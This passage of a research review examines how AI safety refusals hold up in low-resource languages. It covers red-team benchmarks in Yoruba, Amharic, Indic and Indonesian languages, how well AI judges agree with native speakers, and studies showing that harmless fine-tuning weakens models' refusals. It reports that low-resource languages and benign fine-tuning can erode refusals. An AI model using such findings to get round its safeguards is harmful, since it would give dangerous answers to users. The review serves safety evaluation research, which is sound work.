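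The two papers seem to conflict, since the first finds almost no English signal in these languages and the second finds a usable one. This may be partly because they used different kinds of safe text. The second paper used translations of the same harmless requests in every language. The first used a different collection for each language or pair of languages, including ordinary sentences from a translation corpus for Twi. The first paper's Twi vector therefore captures the difference between questions and ordinary sentences as well as the difference between harmful and safe text, which could distort the comparison with English.

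Neither result proves that a model with a weak signal will give unsafe answers. Both papers tested the same versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 in Swahili and Amharic, so the first paper's signal can be compared with the second's refusal rates, although the requests differed.

| Model and language | English signal retained | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 27.3% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
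| Llama 3.1 8B, Amharic | −7.4% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Swahili | −1.1% | 22.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Amharic | −1.2% | 4.4% | 5.4% |

Llama in Swahili has the strongest signal and, as expected, the most refusals. But Qwen refuses five times as often in Swahili as in the other language, even though its signal is nearly the same in both. The retained share is a useful clue about a model, but it can't replace reading the model's answers.

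*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* also estimated how likely the models were to produce a phrase from a list of standard refusals. The average probability was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localized ones. These low figures are hard to interpret because the published table gives no figure for English requests to compare them with, and a model can refuse in words that are not on the list. Hausa had the highest of the four languages, about 3.6%, even though the paper describes the internal signal in Hausa as the weakest.

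The models' responses were often neither refusals nor harmful answers. Native speakers recorded endless repetition, invented content and sudden changes of language. Qwen replied to one Twi request in French, apologizing that the text appeared to be Wolof. The paper's main text presents one Swahili answer from Mistral as compliance by a model that clearly understood the request, but the native speakers' note under the example records only limited understanding.

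### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Human raters can judge understanding separately from harm. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, wrote or adapted 400 openly harmful requests for a Nigerian setting and tested six models on them in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, so comparing it with Yoruba gives some idea of how much of the problem is comprehension.

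Two native speakers per language rated a sample of 2,160 answers, or 120 for each model in each language. They recorded whether the model refused, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order.

| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open, mainly English) | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
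| Llama 3.3 70B (open, mainly English) | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Qwen3 32B (open, multilingual) | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
| Aya 101 (open, trained on 101 languages) | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |

All four open models refused at most 1% of the Yoruba requests. Qwen3 understood only 8% of them and gave harmful answers to 1%, so counting harmful answers alone would rank it as the safest model in Yoruba. In Pidgin, it understood 87% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 28%, twice its English rate.

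GPT-4o mini engaged with most of the Yoruba requests but stopped refusing, and it gave harmful answers to 41% of them, up from 18% in English. Each percentage is based on 120 answers and has a margin of error of about nine points at most, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the requests and kept most of its refusals, so a model that understands Yoruba well may or may not remain safe in it. Training on many languages did not guarantee comprehension or safety. Aya 101 had Yoruba in its training data, but it understood only 28% of the requests and rarely refused in any language.

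Raters judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. A likely reason is that a short, standard refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request. Most of the models tested are also older, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave.

Refusal rates also depended on the kind of harm. On average, the six models refused 52% of requests for harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin, but only 12% in Yoruba. When requests invited ethnic or cultural stereotypes, the models refused 18% in English and 9% in Pidgin, and 44% of the Pidgin answers were harmful. In a language close to English, models may carry over refusals of familiar dangers from English but still lack protection against local prejudice.

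### Inconsistent verdicts in South Asia

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is a much larger test than the Nigerian one, covering 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total. Ten models each answered 500 prompts in every language, for a total of 60,000 answers. The prompts dealt with subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and 125 of the 500 were harmless controls. GPT-4o classified 50.5% of the answers as safe, 18.7% as unsafe, 18.4% as refusals and 12.4% as ambiguous.

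A model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Agreement across 12 languages is a very demanding standard, so this low rate doesn't mean the labels were close to random. If each language independently received the usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). Pattnayak and Chowdhuri must use a looser definition for individual models' consistency scores, which range from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3.

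Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. The judge's instructions allowed it to label an appropriate refusal either "safe" or a "refusal", so identical behavior in Hindi and Odia could receive different labels. The judge also had to label factually wrong answers unsafe, which mixes poor knowledge with harmful behavior. The researchers cut every answer off at 200 tokens, which leaves less text in languages whose words break into more tokens. The judge labeled at least one answer ambiguous because it was incomplete.

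In IndicSafe, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. More than half of Qwen 1.5's answers in Odia were ambiguous. A parent who asks an ordinary health question in Punjabi may get no useful answer from such a model, and a benchmark that rewards refusals would count a refusal here as caution.

### Confused responses

A confused response neither refuses nor complies because the model did not understand the request. The model might repeat the question, treat it as a translation exercise or switch to another language. Many safety tests label answers only as harmful or not harmful, so they group confused responses with refusals.

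Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a preliminary report by a volunteer research team, shows how much the choice of categories can matter. The team tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model from Cohere, with harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian in the same sentence. Before any fine-tuning, a test that sorted responses only into safe and unsafe would rate the model 96% safe. When the team counted confused responses separately, 66% of responses were refusals and about 30% were confused.

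The remaining 4% or so are harmful answers. As a model gets better at the language, the 30% will turn into other kinds of responses, and the two-way score can't be used to predict which kinds. The table below shows some possibilities for 100 harmful requests. The first row is the measured result, and the others are hypothetical calculations.

| What happens to the 30 confused responses | Refused | Harmful answers | Confused | Two-way "safe" score |
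|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay confused (measured) | 66 | 4 | 30 | 96% |
| All become refusals | 96 | 4 | 0 | 96% |
| They split like the answers the model understood | 94 | 6 | 0 | 94% |
| Half become refusals, half harmful | 81 | 19 | 0 | 81% |
| All become harmful answers | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66% |

The third row assumes that the requests that confuse the model resemble the ones it already handles well. They may be the ones where its English safety training has the least influence. The result also comes from partly English sentences in two language pairs, neither of which includes an African language. The rate of confusion in pure Chichewa or Hausa could be quite different.

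This is a serious problem for adaptation because the purpose is to improve the model's grasp of the language. Suppose harmful answers rise from 4% before adaptation to 19% afterwards, while the number of refusals also rises, from 66 to 81. A team that measures only harmful answers might conclude that training destroyed the model's refusals. The model would still have become more dangerous, but it wouldn't have lost the refusals it had, so the remedy would be to teach it more in that language.

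Akinode and colleagues tested two versions of xAI's Grok on 343 requests written for African settings. In Amharic, deflections fell from 50.2% with Grok-3 to 27.4% with its successor, Grok 4.3, while refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2% and harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. In Yoruba, deflections fell by almost the same amount, from 35.3% to 12.9%, but harmful answers also fell, from 24.2% to 18.9%. Better comprehension thus came with more harmful answers in Amharic and fewer in Yoruba. The two versions surely differ in more than their knowledge of these languages, so the comparison gives only a rough picture of what better language skill does by itself.

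Scoring answers only as harmful or non-harmful is least reliable for small models, the kind a clinic could run on a laptop, because many of their non-harmful answers are not refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) sorted the non-harmful answers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In English, 70.1% of these answers were real refusals and 23.8% were failures to produce a usable answer. In six other languages, refusals made up 23.3% to 60.8% and failures 37.5% to 71.2%. For models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and for closed models, refusal remained the largest category in every language.

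A third category helps, but evaluators still have to define it carefully. In TukaBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of harmful requests in English, which it certainly understands. Some of these deflections may have been safe replies that changed the subject or corrected a false premise. Similarly, in the Nigerian test, about half of Qwen3's English answers were neither refusals nor harmful, although it understood nearly all the requests. Evaluators can distinguish sensible replies like these from gibberish by asking raters separately whether the model understood the request, as Anyanwu and colleagues did.

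### Translated requests and answers

Most tests in low-resource languages use requests translated from English, and translation can change what they measure. A translator may soften a threat, choose a word that people don't use, or lose the detail that made the request harmful. A model that answers the altered request politely has passed an easier test than the original English one. If the translation is nonsense, the model may look confused only because the request made no sense.

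Careful teams therefore pay people to correct machine translations. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had reviewers check 720 of their human-translated prompts, and 28 (about 4%) were replaced. Akinode and colleagues found that Google Translate didn't reliably keep the marks that distinguish Yoruba words, and that closed chat models often refused to translate harmful text, so they used an open model adapted to African languages and had native speakers correct its output.

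Translated tests share the cultural gaps of translated training data, and Lemofouet and colleagues concluded that such tests miss many local harms. TukaBench can help measure this because it includes the same 100 requests before and after they were adapted to African settings. In Chichewa, DeepSeek 3.2 failed to refuse 34 of the directly translated requests and 54 of the adapted ones. In English, it refused all the original requests but failed to refuse 22 of the adapted ones. Adapting the requests therefore increased failures by about the same number in both languages. Some of the increase may come from the rewriting rather than the local setting, since the adapted requests were more detailed and not exact equivalents.

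A test that changes both the language and the setting of a request cannot separate their effects. Evaluators would need the original and adapted versions of each request in both English and the target language. The English versions of the adapted requests take little extra work, because translators need them anyway.

Translation can also introduce errors when an evaluator translates a model's answers into English so that an English-language judge can read them. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, though, one study of toxic language found that translating text and then classifying it in English worked better than using multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

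Judging refusals from machine translations is risky, however, because translators tend to produce fluent English even from broken text, and a judge may mistake a confused response for a real answer. The lost negatives that make translated medical advice dangerous can also mislead a judge by turning a warning into an instruction. None of the studies in this section measured how often these errors happen. A study could do so by comparing native speakers' labels of the original answers with other raters' labels of the English translations.

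### AI judges

Hiring native speakers is expensive, so most large tests use an AI model to label answers in the original language. Akinode and colleagues checked this method on 1,500 answers, each labeled as harmful, refused or deflected by three native speakers. GPT-4.1's label matched the majority label on 79.8% of answers in Swahili, 69.5% in Hausa, 66.1% in Chichewa, 60.6% in Yoruba, 57.8% in Igbo and 57.0% in Amharic. Newer models raised average agreement only slightly, from 65.1% with GPT-4.1 to 69.5% with Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% with Claude Opus 5.

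About a third of the labels in TukaBench are in dispute, so the rise in harmful answers from 15.8% to 17.2% could easily come from the judge. The increase in deflections is larger and appears in most models, but the human labels are a better guide to its size.

Other checks gave better results, partly because the judges had easier questions to answer. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, GPT-4o mini only had to decide whether an answer was a refusal, and it agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 answers. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o and human raters reached a kappa of about 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), with 0.69 for Hindi and 0.57 for Nepali. In a separate review of 400 answers, the researchers found 33 unsafe answers that the judge had called safe and 15 harmless ones that it had called unsafe.

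Judge errors can create a gap between languages or hide one. Let p be the true refusal rate, a the share of real refusals that the judge recognizes and b the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals. The judge then reports:

reported rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests in both English and Chichewa. If the judge makes almost no mistakes in English, it reports about 40%. If it correctly labels 95% of the refusals in Chichewa but also labels 20% of the other answers as refusals, it reports 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 50%, and the model appears safer in Chichewa. Labeling other answers as refusals inflates the rate most when real refusals are rare. GPT-4o mini also made this error more often than it missed real refusals, so the 43.9% refusal rate for low-resource languages is more likely too high than too low.

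A team can correct for this by having native speakers label a sample of answers to estimate a and b. Rearranging the formula gives p = (reported rate − b) / (a − b), which in the example is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%.

The correction works only for the model whose answers the speakers labeled. In Yoruba, GPT-4.1's labels matched human labels on 47.8% of Grok-3's answers but on 77.5% of GPT-5.2's. Adaptation changes how a model writes, so it can change the judge's accuracy even if the model refuses as often as before. A team that compares refusal rates before and after adaptation therefore needs native speakers to label a sample of answers from each version.

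## What harmless fine-tuning in another language does to refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples can make it answer more harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on each of two English collections of everyday instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They then sent the models 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Training on Dolly caused somewhat smaller increases.

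A team that fine-tunes a chat model on homework help in Hausa is doing much the same thing, but in a language the model handles less well. The change of language could worsen the damage, or it could leave intact the refusals that the model learned in English.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or it may learn from the examples to answer every request. Researchers have since looked for the change inside the model.

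Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals even without the examples that conflict most with safety training, though leaving those out helps a little. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to test the popular idea that a few unusual examples cause most of the loss of refusals by pushing the weights in the opposite direction from safety training. Before fine-tuning, the model's compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answers, was 6.2%. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to 76.2%. Training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety raised it to 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on how the team ranked them.

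Guo and colleagues think the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they copied the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the start of each answer, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model computes its next word directly from the final layer. Copying that layer would therefore restore most of the preference wherever in the model the damage was.

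Their other test is more convincing. They made fine-tuned models begin each answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. In a model that had received extra safety training on about 10,000 examples before the harmless fine-tuning, compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. With only 256 extra safety examples, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. An apology tends to lead into a refusal in any model, but the model with more safety training began refusing far more often, so some of that training must have survived the harmless fine-tuning.

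Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of why unrelated training causes harm at all. They assume that a safety behavior depends on a small number of directions in the space of possible weights, and that even small movements in those directions are costly. Training on an unrelated task should start out by missing them. But the slope that training follows changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path toward the sensitive directions. If t is training time, γ the strength of the bending and λ the sensitivity, then early in training:

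distance moved in the sensitive directions ≥ constant × γt²

loss of safety ≥ constant × λ × (distance)² = constant × λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. The proof assumes an idealized model that meets its developer's safety aims perfectly before fine-tuning, so the formula isn't a reliable way to predict when a real model will fail. But it shows how a model could look fine for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

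Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, observed something similar when they trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. At each step they measured how far the weights had moved toward those of a version they had deliberately trained to be harmful. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 after the movement slowed. A team that runs its safety test early in training could easily miss such a collapse.

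The form of the refusals may matter too. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests began with the same stock phrase. Models also learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary sentence, which suggests a habit with little connection to what the user asked. The researchers then trained models to explain what was wrong with each request instead. When Mistral 7B was trained this way, further harmless training raised its share of harmful answers from 10.5% to 70.1%. When it was trained on fixed refusals, the share rose from 23.9% to 86.5%. The version trained on explanations remained safer, but the share rose by about 60 percentage points in both, so most of the advantage existed before the harmless training.

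Finally, the damage seems to depend on how unfamiliar the training examples are to the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, which did far less damage than training it on the original answers. If unfamiliarity is the cause, training on text in a language the model rarely writes should be especially damaging. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless text in a language new to a model weakened its refusals.

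### One set of examples in nine languages

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* by Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) is the most thorough test of the effect of language. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 English requests and answers modeled on the Dolly dataset, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Because the content is the same in every language, differences between the trained models should come mainly from the language and translation quality.

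The team used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models small enough to run on a phone or a cheap laptop: Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each model on each of nine languages, for one epoch and for three, and repeated each run with three random seeds, which determine chance events such as the order of the training examples. This produced 324 models (6 × 9 × 2 × 3). The team also trained 27 models at a gentler setting, which brings the total to 357 including the six originals.

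Each model then received the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 topics, in both English and the language it was fine-tuned on. Native speakers reviewed all the translated requests and rewrote any whose meaning had changed. Meta's NLLB-200 translated the answers back into English, and an AI judge then decided whether the model had complied.

Translating answers back is risky, as the previous section explained, but here the team measured the errors. Native speakers checked 100 translated answers per language. In Hindi, 99 kept their meaning, compared with 91 to 95 in Danish, Portuguese, Spanish, Greek and Chinese, and only 74 each in Irish and Tagalog. The team expects such errors to have little effect on the results because a judge can usually recognize compliance in an imperfect translation, but it did not report how often the errors changed the judge's verdict.

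### Compliance rose in some models and fell in others

The table gives compliance rates for the smallest model in each family. Each cell lists the rate before training, after training with the gentler setting, and after training with the main setting. LoRA multiplies its correction to the weights by a scaling factor, which was 2 in the gentler setting and 8 in the main one.

| Model | Trained in | English requests (%) | Requests in the training language (%) |
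|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 / 44.1 / 65.5 | same |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 / 36.8 / 72.0 | 17.7 / 42.5 / 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 / 44.8 / 76.8 | 16.6 / 43.3 / 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 / 35.0 / 38.4 | same |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 / 42.1 / 49.5 | 13.2 / 25.9 / 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 / 43.0 / 50.5 | 23.0 / 25.3 / 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 / 66.8 / 69.8 | same |
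| | Portuguese | 83.2 / 68.6 / 72.5 | 65.7 / 47.9 / 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 / 46.0 / 36.5 | 42.3 / 12.6 / 4.8 |

At the main setting, fine-tuning Gemma on 1,000 harmless Hindi examples raised its compliance with harmful English requests from 30.2% to 76.8%. Better comprehension can't explain the increase, because Gemma could already handle English and its compliance with harmless English requests barely changed.

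The rise from 17.7% to 60.3% in Portuguese is harder to interpret. Before training, the small models usually complied less in other languages than in English. Some of that apparent caution may have been confusion, because the judge did not count confused responses separately from refusals. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in the training language could mean the model had become better at it. Harmless Portuguese requests and native speakers' ratings would help to distinguish better Portuguese from weaker refusals.

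Qwen's compliance with harmful requests in Hindi, by contrast, fell from 42.3% to 4.8%, probably because the model was breaking down rather than learning to refuse. Qwen, the smallest model in the study, also complied with fewer harmless English requests after training. When the team extended training to five epochs, compliance with harmful requests frequently fell to zero across the models, apparently because they could no longer produce usable answers.

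The larger models changed less, but models of different sizes in the same family did not change consistently. Training Gemma 3 4B in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance with harmful English requests, but sharply raised its compliance in the training language. After Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. A team that tested this model only in English would conclude that it had become safer. Training Llama 3.2 3B in any of the nine languages raised its compliance in English, but compliance in the training language rose only when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish.

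A smaller follow-up tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models at 8B and 14B, using the gentler setting and training only in English or Hindi. The Qwen models became less compliant. Llama became more compliant with English requests, but English training affected it more than Hindi training did, the opposite of the Llama 3.2 1B result.

Hawkins and colleagues say that languages other than English amplify the effects of fine-tuning. In about two-thirds of cases, training and testing a model in another language increased compliance more than doing both in English. But they compare ratios, and the same rise in percentage points produces a larger ratio when the starting rate is low. For Gemma 3 1B, Hindi training multiplied compliance in Hindi by 2.5, while English training multiplied compliance in English by 2.2. Yet compliance rose by only 25.4 percentage points in Hindi, compared with 35.3 in English.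 The rise in percentage points is a better measure of how many more dangerous answers users will receive.

Results at the gentler setting also weaken the case for a general language effect. Hindi and English training left Gemma almost equally compliant in English, and Portuguese training did less damage than either. For Llama, both Portuguese and Hindi training remained clearly worse than English. The language of the examples matters in some models, but a team can't assume that a given language will have the same effect in every model.

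### The shift inside the models

To look for a cause, Hawkins and colleagues measured how training changed the way each model separates harmful from harmless requests. They used 44 harmful requests, one from each SORRY-Bench topic, and 44 harmless ones, all in English. For a given layer, they calculated a safety direction v in the same way as the refusal direction in the previous section, by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They did this before and after fine-tuning and took the difference:

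Δv = v_after − v_before

Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose that before training the average hidden states are (8, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, so v is (7, 0). After training they are (6, 3) and (2, 2), so v is (4, 1). The shift Δv is (−3, 1), and its length is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2.

The team took Δv from a layer about 80% of the way through each model, reduced it to two dimensions so that models could be compared, and measured its length. The results depended on the model:

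- In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small shifts went with more refusals, and larger shifts with compliance close to the original rate.
- In both Llama models, small shifts went with the largest increases in compliance, and larger shifts with fewer harmful answers.
- In Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, there was no consistent relationship.

Training on English caused the largest shift in five of the six models, but the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. The size of the shift is hard to square with the idea that less familiar material does more damage, since English is the language the models know best. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small shift leaves a model uncertain about English requests, and that model families differ in whether they refuse or comply when uncertain.

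That is a reasonable guess, but the measure is too crude to confirm it. The length of Δv doesn't show which way the model moved. In the invented example, a model whose v changed to (10, 1) would have a shift of the same length, even though its harmful and harmless requests would be further apart than before. There are also only nine training languages per model, and English, which usually lies at one end of the range, may account for much of the trend. Using a single layer is another weakness, because *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026), a study of filtering training data, found safety information spread over several layers. Since all the requests were in English, the analysis can't explain why refusals changed in Hindi or Portuguese.

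### Why ability tests miss the change

Most teams test an adapted model's knowledge and language skills before release, but those tests may not reveal that it refuses less often. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent link between compliance and scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard multiple-choice knowledge test. Among the Gemma 3 1B models, those with higher scores tended to be more compliant. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose as scores fell. In three of the other four models, compliance generally fell while scores improved or stayed the same.

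The models' ability to predict English text did not explain the changes in compliance either. It improved after one epoch of training, with no large differences between training languages, even though compliance changed dramatically in some models.

Guo and colleagues found that a model can lose refusals and still do well on ability tests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples, which raised compliance from 6.2% to 44.8%. Its score on the full knowledge test fell only from 68.6 to 65.3, and its score on a reading test rose from 83.7 to 86.2. Knowledge tests don't detect the loss of refusals because they contain no requests that a model should refuse.

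### How far the results apply to low-resource languages

The study covers few low-resource languages. It includes no African language, and the developers of all six models list all nine languages as supported. Eight of the nine are in class 3 or above on Joshi and colleagues' 0-to-5 scale of language resources, and Irish is in class 2, the same class as Swahili and Amharic.

The Irish results are also the least reliable. When native speakers checked a tenth of the training examples, they judged 17% of the Irish ones inaccurate and another 26% only partly accurate. They judged no more than 2% inaccurate in any other language. Irish was the only training language that did not sharply raise Gemma 3 1B's compliance. This could mean refusals survive better when a team trains in a language with little data, but the model may also have learned little from bad translations, or written Irish too poor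 for the judge to count as compliance.

The team calculated the rank correlation between the nine languages' classes and the change in compliance in each language. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.84 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.70 for Gemma 3 1B, so in these two models, training in a language with *more* data tended to cause a greater shift toward compliance. The correlations for the other four models were also positive but could easily be due to chance. For English requests, none of the six correlations was statistically significant.

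Even the two stronger correlations are uncertain. The team calculated 12 correlations, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, but the lowest was 0.005. Confused responses could also produce the same pattern, because a model that writes poor Irish or Tagalog has more trouble giving a harmful answer that the judge will recognize. The study suggests that the damage does not simply increase as a language's data gets scarcer, but it does not show that refusals survive adaptation to Hausa.

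Real adaptation projects also train much longer. The Chichewa team, for example, used about 720 times as many fine-tuning examples as Hawkins and colleagues. More training could weaken refusals further, or it could help the model understand and refuse requests that once confused it. The Chichewa model's refusals also depend on the merge with Google's chat model, which the nine-language study did not include. The nine-language study does establish that 1,000 harmless examples are enough to change a small chat model's refusals substantially, including in a language that the examples did not contain.

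### How stable the scores are

A difference in compliance before and after fine-tuning can also come from chance or the choice of test. Fraser and colleagues measured these effects with Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using the same 440 English requests as Hawkins and colleagues. They trained each model on Alpaca and on Dolly for up to five epochs, with several random seeds, and tested 150 versions.

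In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests, depending only on the seed and on chance in generating the answers. Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model, more than they did for the original model.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. The Llama models were more compliant on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained versions, which would have had little safety training to lose. The size of the rise may therefore not apply to a chat model, though the variation between seeds is still informative.

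Gemma's rise in the table from 30.2% to 76.8% is far too large to be explained by the choice of random seed, especially as it is an average of three runs. Llama's rise from 34.5% to 38.4% after English training could be noise. After Hindi training, Llama's compliance in Hindi rose slightly at the gentler setting, from 23.0% to 25.3%, but fell to 13.7% at the main one. Depending on the setting, a single run could therefore have suggested that Hindi training makes Llama either safer or less safe in Hindi.

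Training settings also affect the amount of damage. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates, which make each change to the weights larger, and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA limited the damage when there were few examples. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests, less than before training, but this protection was mostly gone by 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raised compliance to 71.2% and lowered the knowledge score from 68.6 to 28.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing. No competent team would release a model in that condition, so the compliance figure overstates the danger of a well-run project.

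The choice of test can even determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on five harmless English datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. After training on school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer harmful answers to the SORRY-Bench requests than the original model did, but more to a different set. The number of harmful answers also generally fell after the first epoch or two, so the result depended on when the team stopped training.

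Broken answers can raise or lower a model's safety score, depending on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct answer is always a single letter. The model then often responded to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labeled many of these letters unsafe. In the nine-language study, by contrast, failed answers probably made Qwen3 0.6B look safer.

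All these stability checks used English. In Hausa or Chichewa, errors by translators and judges would add to the variation from seeds and settings. A team with the budget for only one training run can still test the finished model several times at the temperature it plans to use, which takes little compute. Training a second copy with another seed takes more compute but shows whether the result was specific to the first run.

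## How safe released regional models are compared with the models they came from

The fine-tuning experiments in the previous section changed little besides the training language, but teams that release a regional model usually combine several adaptation steps. Tests of the finished models can therefore measure how safe they are, but can't identify which step was responsible. In the most detailed such test, which covers Indonesia, some regional models gave far more unsafe answers than general-purpose models of similar size, while others gave fewer.

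### Building and scoring IndoSafety

In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,514 harmful or sensitive prompts in formal Indonesian and tested ten models. More than half of the prompts came from two English safety collections, which the team translated with Google's translation service. In a sample of the translations, about a quarter of those from one collection read badly, and about a quarter from the other didn't suit Indonesia. A native speaker then edited the whole set, replacing social security numbers with Indonesian identity numbers and pounds with kilograms.

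The remaining prompts, just over 1,000, cover topics specific to Indonesia, such as ethnic groups, local religions, separatism, disputed history and the supernatural. The team wrote 321 of them by hand and used QwQ-32B, an open model, to generate more like them. They had considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but those models' safety filters blocked the task. People checked every generated prompt.

To compare languages, the team machine-translated 500 of the prompts into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and native speakers corrected the drafts. Indonesian is in class 3 on Joshi and colleagues' scale, so the three regional languages better represent low-resource conditions.

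GPT-4o judged each response by answering two or three yes-or-no questions, and the response was labeled unsafe if any answer was yes. For prompts about misinformation or about people relying too much on chatbots, one question was whether the response dealt with a topic best left to a certified expert, such as a doctor. Under that rule, accurate advice about a child's fever could be labeled unsafe. Confused responses had no separate category, so a garbled answer could be labeled safe.

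Azmi and colleagues compared the labels of the judge, GPT-4o, with human labels on 200 answers in formal and colloquial Indonesian. The labels agreed on 93% of the answers, but most answers were safe, which makes high agreement easy. Of the 30 answers that people considered unsafe, GPT-4o missed nine. If its error rates were the same for every model, these errors would make a real gap between two models look about a third smaller. The team did not check the judge in Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau.

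### Four regional models and their relatives

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the 2,014 formal Indonesian prompts that the team left out of the language comparison. Malicious use covers requests for help with crimes, unethical acts or disinformation, which are closest to the harmful requests in earlier sections. SEA-LION appears twice because the paper is inconsistent about which version the team tested.

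| Regional model | All prompts | Malicious use | General chat model | All prompts | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahabat-AI 9B | 19.3 | 5.3 | Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Sailor2 8B | 36.7 | 28.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1 | 6.2 |
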